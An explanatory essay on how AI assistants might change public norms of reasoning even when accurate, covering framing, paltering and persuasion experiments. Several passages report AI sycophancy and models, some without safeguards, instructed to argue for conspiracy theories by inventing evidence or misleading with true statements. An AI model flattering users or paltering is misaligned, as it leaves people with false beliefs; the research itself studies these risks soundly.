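# How AI assistants could change public norms of reasoning while telling the truth

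## What are norms of reasoning, and how could accurate answers change them?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots and writing tools that run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. People use them to answer questions, give advice, summarise documents and draft text. Public worry about their effect on knowledge is mostly about false answers, such as invented court cases or bad medical advice. But people who argue, vote and work together rely on shared expectations about how to form and defend beliefs, and a large part of the public now takes its questions to the same few assistants. Even if every answer were accurate, assistants could shift those expectations through which facts they include, how similar their answers are and how easy those answers are to accept.

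The most detailed count of use comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its academic collaborators. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT each week in July 2025. They sent about 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. About half of the messages asked for information or advice, and most of the rest asked for a piece of work, such as a draft or some code. These totals cover one company's consumer product and are more than a year old, so they understate current use. In a six-country survey that included non-users, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) found that 24 per cent of people used an AI tool every week to get information, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Only 6 per cent used one weekly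 to get news.

### What makes a way of reasoning a norm

Philosophers often use "norm" for a standard that a person ought to meet whatever anyone else does, such as believing what the evidence supports. The worry about assistants concerns norms in a more sociological sense, as rules that members of a group hold each other to. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) argues that such rules exist only as long as people collectively believe in them. She imagines the last person on Earth, for whom truth-telling no longer makes sense because there is nobody left to talk to.

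The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out Cristina Bicchieri's definition, which rests on two beliefs. People have an empirical expectation if they believe that enough of their group follows the rule in relevant situations. They have a normative expectation if they believe that enough of the group expects them to follow it, and perhaps will punish them if they don't. The punishment is informal, such as ridicule, gossip or a worse reputation. A rule is a social norm when people prefer to follow it on condition that they hold both beliefs.

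A norm of reasoning is a norm about how people should form, support, question or revise beliefs. Councillors, for example, give reasons for their proposals because they expect reasons from each other, and one who defends a bus lane with "because I want one" loses standing. Other norms of reasoning lead a chair to let a motion's opponents speak before the vote, a doctor to admit that she can't identify a rash, and a reporter to ring the person she is about to quote. These norms govern actions because norms apply to things people can control, and few people can choose what to believe.

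Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for cases where people's behavior depends on what others do or expect, and where each person has some temptation to defect. Someone who would check every source even if nobody else did, and nobody cared, is following a personal principle. Brushing one's teeth is a habit, however common, because nobody does it on condition that others do. Driving on the right is conditional, but it is a convention because it serves each driver's own interest. Reasoning in public offers plenty of temptations to defect, because finding good reasons takes work and exposes a person to being wrong.

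She models the temptation with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Her example is cooperation in general. Applied to two people in an argument, each of whom can either give reasons or merely assert, the ranking of outcomes looks like this:

| What the two people do | No norm (self, other) | Norm of reason-giving (self, other) |
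|---|---|---|
| Both give reasons | second, second | best, best |
| Self gives reasons, other asserts | worst, best | worst, third |
| Self asserts, other gives reasons | best, worst | third, worst |
| Both assert | third, third | second, second |

Without the norm, each person does better by asserting, whatever the other does, so both assert. The norm changes what they want, so that giving reasons becomes the better reply to someone who gives reasons, while asserting remains the better reply to someone who asserts. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both give reasons and one where both assert, and which one a group reaches depends on what its members expect of each other.

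A norm can fail without anyone turning against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an honest community that a large group of thieves moves into. In time the residents stop expecting honesty, see no reason to be honest themselves, and the norm disappears. The expectations that undermine a norm can also be mistaken. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. If people came to believe that others no longer check what they repeat, that belief alone could lead them to check less themselves.

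Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood offer a rival account that drops the condition about behaviour. They hold that a norm exists when a significant share of a group has attitudes that support a principle, and a significant share knows this. If everyone stopped checking sources but still blamed each other for it, the norm would survive on this account, but on Bicchieri's it would no longer influence what people do. A fall in source-checking is therefore a warning sign, but researchers would still have to ask people what they expect and what they would criticise.

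### True, honest and not misleading

A true statement matches the facts. An honest speaker says what she believes, though she may be mistaken. An answer misleads if it leaves its reader with a false impression, which depends on what the reader infers as well as on the words.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained the inference in his 1975 essay *Logic and Conversation*. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, and Grice broke that assumption into four groups of maxims. Speakers should say as much as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear and orderly (manner). In his best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student who is applying for a philosophy post, and the letter mentions only good English and regular attendance. The reader assumes the professor would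 have praised the student's philosophy if he could, and concludes that it is poor. If the student had been brilliant at philosophy, the letter would have deceived the reader even if both points were true. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt, Finnveden and colleagues, 2021) asks which of these standards developers should hold AI systems to. Honesty is hard to judge because that requires knowing what a system believes, if it believes anything. The paper therefore concentrates on truthfulness, a property of the statements themselves, and proposes that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known better. It also distinguishes narrow truthfulness, which requires only that a system avoid stating falsehoods and so allows silence, from broad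 truthfulness, which also requires the system to avoid misleading with true statements, to be clear and informative, and to be open about the limits of its knowledge. The narrow standard is easier to check because a judge can take one sentence at a time, but an assistant could meet it perfectly and still have every effect discussed below.

Even the broad standard leaves much unsettled about what an answer should include. No answer of readable length can include everything relevant to a contested question, and people often disagree about which omissions mislead.

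### One question, two accurate answers

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether her city should bring in rent control. A good answer might draw on *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019), which examines a 1994 vote in San Francisco that extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. Tenants in those buildings became about 20 per cent less likely to move. Their landlords also cut the rental housing they supplied by 15 per cent, by selling to owner-occupiers or redeveloping, which probably pushed up rents elsewhere in the city.

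One accurate answer opens with the tenants who could stay, explains what a forced move costs an elderly person or a child in school, and adds at the end that some landlords withdrew housing from the market. Another opens with the 15 per cent, explains that people looking for a flat bear the cost, and mentions in a subordinate clause that sitting tenants stayed longer. Both answers report both findings, but someone who reads only the first may well lean towards rent control, while someone who reads only the second may lean against it. The answers differ in their framing, which is how they select, order, emphasise or word the same facts.

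If several thousand people in the city ask much the same question before a public meeting and all receive similar answers, speakers on every side will make the same few points, and an alternative such as housing allowances may never come up. This is homogenization, a fall in the variety of expressions, arguments or opinions across a group. Even a perfectly balanced answer would have this effect if everybody got it. The answers would also do some good, since some of those people would otherwise have arrived without having heard of the supply problem.

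At the meeting, a neighbour asks the tenant how anyone could know that rent control caused the 15 per cent. She doesn't know; she deferred to the assistant, accepting its figure without weighing the reasons herself. Such deference is common and often sensible, as when a patient trusts a pharmacist. It affects norms of reasoning when people begin to accept "the assistant told me" as a reply to a challenge, or when people who would once have said "I don't know" now have a confident answer ready.

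She may also never argue with the neighbour. Assistants tend to agree with or flatter their users, which is called sycophancy, so if she told the assistant which side she was on, it may have given her the best true arguments for that side. She may then find the neighbour's objections more tiresome than the chat, and take her next doubts to the assistant. Arguing with people who disagree is a skill and a custom, and both could weaken if fewer people do it.

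Better accuracy would not obviously help with any of this, and it could make deference worse. Hila (2024) makes this argument in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, which distinguishes beliefs justified because the believer understands the grounds for them from beliefs justified only because they came from a reliable source. On this view, language models reliably pass on information without any grasp of why it is true. Hila argues that the more reliable they become, the less incentive people have to understand anything for themselves, and that the norm of understanding one's reasons erodes across society as a result.

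The argument assumes that justification produces knowledge only when it involves understanding. Epistemologists known as reliabilists deny this, and would say that the tenant knows the figure if her source is dependable. But the prediction about incentives does not depend on this premise, because people may stop seeking reasons whether or not philosophers would credit them with knowledge. Hila worries about trust that nobody checks, so a person who cannot judge a claim on its merits still meets the standard if she consistently evaluates the reliability of her sources. In her own field of competence, though, she has a duty to apply these standards.

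### Three levels of evidence

Claims about assistants and public reasoning can rest on three kinds of findings. The first is a property of the assistants' output. For example, a researcher might put the rent question to several assistants a thousand times and find that most answers open with the loss of supply. The second is an effect on users. Researchers might randomly assign people to read one answer or the other and find that their opinions move apart. The third is a change in a community's norms, which requires people in the city to expect different conduct from each other. For instance, they might no longer expect a speaker to explain a figure she cites.

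A slant in an assistant's output may not affect anyone. Readers may skim past it, know the subject already, distrust the assistant or hear the other side elsewhere. Even if it does affect readers, the norm may not change, because the effect may fade within a week or different assistants may push people in opposite directions. People may also change their own habits while holding others to the old rule. For example, many people who skip the sources still expect a newspaper to check them. Norms can also shift when private habits have hardly changed, because norms depend on beliefs about other people, as the landlords' mistaken guesses suggest. Adding up the effects on individuals could therefore overestimate or underestimate the change in a norm.

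The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to measure expectations, developed by Krupka and Weber. They asked participants how socially appropriate an action was and rewarded them for matching the most common answer among the others. The reward gives participants a reason to report what they think the group believes rather than their own opinion. Researchers could use the same method every year to ask how acceptable it is to answer a challenge by citing an assistant.

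Much writing on the subject describes how changes in individuals could lead to changes in society. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that individual patterns of use can add up to changes in how teams, organisations and societies think. In its workplace example, AI lets some people work faster, employers may come to expect that speed from everyone, and a useful tool becomes a necessity. The paper also cites other researchers' warning that a community may remember shared events differently if people ask chatbots about them instead of piecing the story together in conversation. These mechanisms are plausible, and the paper is right to present them as possibilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment written for policymakers, finds that some AI risks have robust empirical support, while the case for others rests on modelling, laboratory studies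 and theory.

### The broadest statement of the worry

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) make the broadest version of the case in *AI Epistemic Risks*, a synthesis by thirty researchers from computer science, psychology and political science. They define epistemic risks as risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its information environment healthy, and they describe three ways AI can weaken that capacity. First, AI can persuade and manipulate people, both when someone misuses it for politics or profit and when nobody intends harm, as with sycophancy. Second, it invites cognitive offloading, in which people hand over mental work to a tool, in a way they consider qualitatively different from earlier technologies. Third, people and AI systems learn from each other's output, and AI systems also learn from other AI systems, which can narrow the range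 of ideas they all draw on.

Much of this list goes beyond accurate answers, including deliberate manipulation and incitement to crime. Sycophancy, offloading and the narrowing of ideas can still occur when answers are accurate, and an accurate answer can persuade through its framing. The paper presents some links more confidently than others. It says that feedback loops already drive homogenization, that fragmentation into separate camps is possible, and that the three mechanisms likely amplify one another. Its argument for "compounding systemic risk" depends mostly on that last claim, which is about whole societies.

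Yang and colleagues also hold that AI could improve collective reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default. They propose changes to the design of AI systems, the way people interact with them, institutions and wider incentives. Three of them, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, had already published evidence supporting the view that AI can improve reasoning. They reported in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI model, which answered each person's own evidence with facts, reduced belief in a chosen conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, and that the reduction persisted two months later.

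## How can true statements steer people?

Anyone who answers a question has to choose which facts to mention and how to word them, and both choices can influence a reader even when every sentence is true. Researchers call the choice of facts "emphasis framing" and the choice of wording "equivalence framing".

Equivalence framing puts one fact in different words. A writer could report the same result from the San Francisco study of rent control as "landlords cut the rental housing they supplied by 15 per cent" or "landlords went on supplying 85 per cent as much rental housing". The first draws attention to the loss, and the second makes it sound modest. A careful reader can undo this framing because she can work out either sentence from the other.

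Emphasis framing means selecting some facts over others, or giving some more space. The two answers to the tenant differed in this way, and either could have left out one of the findings altogether. Careful reading doesn't help much with an omission, because the reader can't restore a fact she has never seen. No one can avoid emphasis framing entirely, because every answer of readable length leaves something out.

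Choosing which facts to mention often helps the listener. A pharmacist might tell a patient about the one side effect that matters to him and skip thirty that don't. Selection becomes paltering when it leaves the listener with a false impression. For example, a man selling a car that has broken down twice this month palters if a buyer asks whether it is reliable and he says only that it started first time this morning. He means to mislead, and most accounts of paltering include that intention. Whether an assistant has intentions is disputable, but researchers can still check whether its statements were true and whether its readers ended up further from the truth.

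### Four findings out of ten

In a simple example, only ten findings bear on a claim, all independent of each other. Four support it and six count against it. Each supporting finding doubles the odds that the claim is true, and each opposing finding halves them. This is the right adjustment if, say, a study supports the claim two-thirds of the time when the claim is true and one-third of the time when it is false.

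In this example, ten findings bear on a claim. Four support it, each doubling the odds that it is true, and six count against it, each halving them. A reader starts at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1. If she hears only the four supporting findings, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If she hears all ten, the odds fall to 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. The four findings are accurate and she weighed each correctly, but hearing only those four leaves her confident in a claim that the full evidence makes improbable.

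Her mistake was to treat the four as if nobody had picked them. If she knows the speaker picked them, she can correct for that, but how much she can correct depends on what else she knows.

| What the reader knows when she hears four supporting findings | Where her belief should end |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the selection, so she takes the four as all there is | 94% |
| Ten findings exist, and the speaker had room for four and preferred supporting ones | 69% |
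| The speaker mentioned every supporting finding, but the total is as likely to be four as ten | 51% |
| Ten findings exist, and the speaker mentioned every supporting one | 20% |

In the bottom row, the listener's correction is perfect. The speaker would have mentioned any finding that helped his case, so she can infer that the six he left out count against it.

A short answer from an assistant is more like the second row. A speaker who can draw on ten findings can produce four supporting ones about 98 per cent of the time if the claim is true, but also about 44 per cent of the time if it is false. Hearing four is therefore weak evidence, and a reader who allows for this stops at 69 per cent. That is the best estimate she can make from what she heard, but it is still far from 20 per cent because, however suspicious she is, she doesn't have the results of the six studies she never heard about.

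Jurors know which side each lawyer is on, and the opposing lawyer supplies whatever the first one left out. Someone who asks an assistant a factual question usually has neither advantage. She doesn't know how many studies exist and has no particular reason to think she is hearing from an advocate.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories with accurate claims

The arithmetic shows how selection could affect an ideal reader. For real readers, there is experimental evidence. Earlier research had found that a conversation with an AI model can reduce belief in a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can also increase belief. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only those who answered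 between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it, and the participants then rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false, so a rise in belief was nearly always a move away from the truth.

The first three experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The first used a version without its safeguards and the second used the ordinary version, and the instructions in both allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, with 818 participants, the researchers told the ordinary version to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Another AI model with web access then scored the chatbot's factual claims for accuracy from 0 to 100.

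| Version of GPT-4o | Accuracy score when arguing for / against | Share of claims clearly false, for / against | Change in belief, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, free to invent | 65.0 / 77.2 | 26.5% / 11.8% | +13.6 / −12.1 |
| Ordinary, free to invent | 67.5 / 87.0 | 22.8% / 4.5% | +11.9 / −12.9 |
| Ordinary, told to be accurate | 85.6 / 89.9 | 5.9% / 4.0% | +4.6 / −11.0 |

When the model was allowed to make things up, it moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from one. Instructing it to be accurate hardly changed how persuasive it was against the theories, but made it roughly two-thirds less persuasive for them. This is good evidence that truth can have an advantage. Fewer true facts support a false theory, so a chatbot that has to stick to true facts has less evidence to use.

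The chatbot still raised belief in theories that were mostly false, using claims that scored almost as high for accuracy as those on the other side. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out the context that would explain them, or place two true claims side by side so that the reader connected them. They argue that the local truth of each claim may be a poor guide to the global truth of the conclusion. A few claims in the third experiment were false, so it isn't a perfect test of true statements. But in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points, slightly more than the average.

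Refusals also explain part of the smaller effect. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations where the model was told to argue for the theory, it did not, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Often it began to lay out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Costello and colleagues attribute the accurate chatbot's weaker effect largely to such cases, but the split looks more even in their own figures. For the overall average to be 4.6, belief must have risen by nearly 8 points in the conversations where the model did argue for the theory, compared with 11.9 for the ordinary model when it was free to invent. On that arithmetic, refusals explain a little under half of the difference, and weaker arguments explain the rest.

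To measure truth's advantage when the model does as it is told, Costello and colleagues also compared only the conversations in which the model would have been willing to argue either side. In these, arguing for the theory moved people 3.1 points less than arguing against it, though the plausible range runs from almost nothing to about 6 points. They had registered their analyses of the other three experiments in advance, but not of this one, and they call its results exploratory. A sensible conclusion is that accuracy makes it harder to argue for a falsehood, but that much of the protection came from the model's reluctance to argue for it at all.

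In the first two experiments, a second chatbot rebutted the false claims one by one, and belief fell below its starting level. One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after a conversation full of invented evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction. When the claims are true, the second chatbot has less to rebut. It would have to supply the facts that the first one left out, and someone would first have to notice that they were missing.

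In the fourth experiment, newer models were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but between two-fifths and nine-tenths of their claims were false, so these results have little bearing on accurate answers. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theories and lowered belief by 14 points.

Before and after the conversation, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post in favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude, Grok or Gemini had instructions to argue for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, and none of the three increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory instead, it fell by 20.8 points.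 People who talked to Claude, Grok or Gemini became more convinced of the theory, but not much more willing to say so in public. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care with content that might be false when others will see it. That would fit a norm in Bicchieri's sense, since people who expect criticism for spreading doubtful claims have a reason not to share them, even if they privately believe them. However, the posts were hypothetical, and nobody asked the participants what criticism they expected.

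### The weight of numbers

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject because most of them have little real evidence behind them. Political questions generally have plenty of true facts on each side, and how many of those facts a person hears seems to matter a great deal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values.

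Instructing the models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. Simply instructing them to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and moral appeals did worse than that. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Across the eight strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers randomised the strategies but not the number of claims, so other differences in how the models argued may explain some of that association.

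Most of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness increased. When instructed to focus on facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers also tested two open-source models, one small and one large, using another model to pick whichever of several possible replies it predicted would be most persuasive. On average, this made the two models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

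Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that falsehoods were what persuaded people. If they were, a more accurate assistant would be less persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Inaccurate claims also had no additional persuasive effect once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. Falsehoods therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the claims persuade.

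In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, telling the model to be accurate did weaken its case for the theories. The difference in topics probably explains much of this. A model arguing for or against rent control can replace a false claim with a true one that supports the same point, but a model arguing that the moon landings were a hoax will often have no true claim to use instead. If so, accuracy offers the least protection on the contested political questions where people most need to hear both sides.

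### Against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 competitive debaters in typed conversations with members of the public. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international tournament, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

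Forty-three of the debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used more facts but were not significantly more persuasive, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. The gap closed only when the researchers matched the AI to the debaters' pace by making it wait about a minute and a half before each reply and cutting its messages from nearly 300 words to about 55. The AI then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

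The AI's edge over these experts therefore came mostly from making more claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive they were, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Omissions are presumably even harder to spot, since a listener can at least look up a false claim.

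It isn't known why more claims persuade more, and the experiments can't distinguish between three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little, as the findings did in the worked example. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. Or people may take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims. The third explanation would raise the most concern about accurate assistants, because an assistant that can find twenty true points for a weak position would then persuade about as well as one with twenty good reasons.

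When the researchers went back to participants five to ten months later, most of the effect had worn off. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation of about 15 minutes evidently has little lasting effect, but the study didn't test what happens when people return to the same assistant every day, as many do.

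### A precedent on Facebook

In all these experiments, the researchers told a model which side to take and paid people to listen. Accurate but misleading vaccine news spread on Facebook without either of these conditions. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how such stories affected Americans' willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine in the first three months of 2021.

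MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes randomised experiments in which people saw headlines from 130 stories and then reported whether they intended to get vaccinated. How strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for a person's health reliably predicted its effect. The researchers then used ratings from members of the public and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 widely viewed links about the vaccine, and combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who had seen the link.

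Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view than unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine, but they drew only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 per cent. According to estimates in CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious-disease research centre, flagged stories lowered the average user's intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points, while the unflagged stories lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

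The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together. The headline was true, and the article said that nobody yet knew the cause of death. But most people on social media read only the headline, and Grice's maxim of relevance would lead them to assume that the writer mentioned the vaccine because it had something to do with the death. In the terms of the worked example, they have heard one finding, but haven't heard about the millions of people who had the same injection and were fine.

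These totals are uncertain. Some unflagged stories may well have contained errors, because fact-checkers never look at most stories. The effects on what people intended to do are also predictions, extrapolated from 130 headlines to thousands of others. An exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have had the vaccine without this material rests on further assumptions. The main comparison is more reliable, because the gap in views is so large that even sizeable errors in the predicted effects would not change the ranking.

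David Rand, who also worked on the conspiracy experiments, advises headline writers to ask whether a headline is false and whether it is likely to give people a false belief. The same advice would suit an assistant, since a fact-checker who checked each statement separately would pass the *Tribune*'s headline and most of what GPT-4o wrote when instructed to be accurate. An assistant offers one protection that a headline lacks, because a reader can ask it what else might have killed the doctor, but people may not ask often. Costello and colleagues report that in the accurate-claims experiment, the chatbot wrote about 1,250 words in an average conversation and the person wrote about 120.

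## Which way do ordinary answers push opinion?

In most experiments so far, researchers told a model which side to argue for. People who ask an assistant about a strike or a housing policy usually give no such instruction, yet the answer may still lean one way. Researchers call this unrequested lean "latent bias". It can come from the text a model learns from or from the later training that shapes its answers, and developers find it hard to remove.

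### Two accurate histories

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a latent bias affects readers. The researchers gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the Third World Liberation Front's student protests of 1968, which led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read text from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked either to write as a historian and teacher, with no political instruction, or to take a liberal or conservative perspective. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

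Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| What people read | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 |
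| GPT-4o, liberal perspective | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative perspective | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The last column gives d, which is each difference divided by the spread of people's opinions. A d of 0.14 is small. A randomly chosen reader of the ordinary AI summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54 times in 100. But GPT-4o's ordinary summaries, written without any request for a slant, had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones.

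The result is fragile, though. The ordinary summaries had no statistically significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately. Small samples could explain that. If readers were split equally among the versions, only about 480 people read each one, and a third of that is too few to reliably detect a shift of a tenth of a point. However, a further analysis found moderate support for no effect within each group. The deliberately liberal summaries moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative ones reliably moved only conservatives.

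Both events were also protests by left-wing movements. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ordinary summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, leaned liberal too, but nobody tested how those summaries affected readers. And the experiment measured distance from Wikipedia, which may itself be slanted.

Other models may lean differently. The news site PsyPost describes an analysis in which Western models were more positive about figures associated with liberal values, such as human rights, while Chinese models favoured figures associated with state stability.

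Readers who suspect a bias are harder to influence. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against their side made it less effective at persuading them out of the misconception.

### Compared with a web search

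People who don't ask an assistant will often look the question up some other way, so a fair test compares the two. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for the UK government's AI Security Institute in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. Their survey suggests that about 13 per cent of eligible voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote before the 2024 general election.

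In the main trial, 1,147 people in Britain rated how far they agreed with true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Research increased belief in the true claims and reduced belief in the false ones. The gains were almost identical with either tool, and the difference fell within a range the researchers had defined in advance as negligible. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search engine users.

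This is good evidence that ordinary answers can inform people about politics. The UK AI Security Institute's own summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, concludes that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. But the trial covered only short sessions with older models, most of which could not search the web. Chatbots and search engines have also become harder to separate, because many search engines now put an AI summary above their links.

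People in the trial who researched a topic came to agree more with progressive views and less with conservative ones, and the shift was again about the same with a chatbot as with a search engine. So a shift to the left after using an assistant does not by itself show that the assistant has a latent bias. The facts on these four topics may favour progressive positions, or the web pages that people find and that models learn from may lean that way. The trial can't separate these explanations.

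### A pull towards the centre?

Besides left or right, answers could push opinion towards or away from the extremes. The writer Dan Williams argues that assistants push it away from them, the reverse of what many people blame social media for doing. Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026) quotes him calling assistants a "technocratising force" that shifts influence back towards experts. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a critical post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, quotes his explanation that human experts can come across as condescending, whereas a chatbot can give the same view without making anyone feel looked down on.

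In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026), John Burn-Murdoch examined which way chatbots push political opinion. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), his data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. He found that all the chatbots he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism. Hardliners on both sides still moved towards the centre, on average, when the chatbot knew their politics.

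No members of the public took part in these conversations. An article in UnHerd (2026), an online magazine, explains and attacks the method. Burn-Murdoch had language models play the part of users and discuss political subjects with each chatbot. He then calculated where each user's opinion would end up:

new opinion = 0.8 × the user's opinion + 0.2 × the chatbot's answer

With this formula, anyone whose opinion is more extreme than the chatbot's answer must end up closer to the centre. The analysis therefore measured where chatbots' answers lie and assumed that people would move towards them.

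The UnHerd article objects that the 20 per cent weight is poorly founded. Burn-Murdoch based it on the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which mostly tested models instructed to persuade. This is a fair criticism of the size of the predicted shift, but a smaller weight would not change its direction. The objection that simulated users may not respond as people do is more damaging, because real people might not move towards the answer at all. The article also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, but he reports that his result holds after accounting for it.

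From Arse to Elbow questions what counted as extreme. The survey questions were meant to separate Democrats from Republicans, so the far-left end of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position. On this account, some of the people chatbots "moderated" held ordinary party views. The post also points out that opinions still formed two camps after people used the chatbots. It argues that chatbots promote conventional wisdom, which will sometimes be wrong, and marginalise unorthodox views. A pull towards experts is valuable on vaccine safety, where the evidence is strong, but harder to defend on issues such as how much inequality a country should accept, where people disagree partly about values.

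### A preference for what already exists

Some of what looks like moderation may be a preference for existing arrangements. *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, *Environmental Research Communications*, 2026) presents evidence of such a preference. A ScholarPeer news report, *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), describes a typical pair of questions. When a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 per cent, the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

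The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave a total of 28,800 answers. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots supported going ahead 70 per cent of the time when the plan already existed and 34 per cent when it was new. The choice of chatbot explained only 6.2 per cent of the variation, so the tendency seems to be widely shared.

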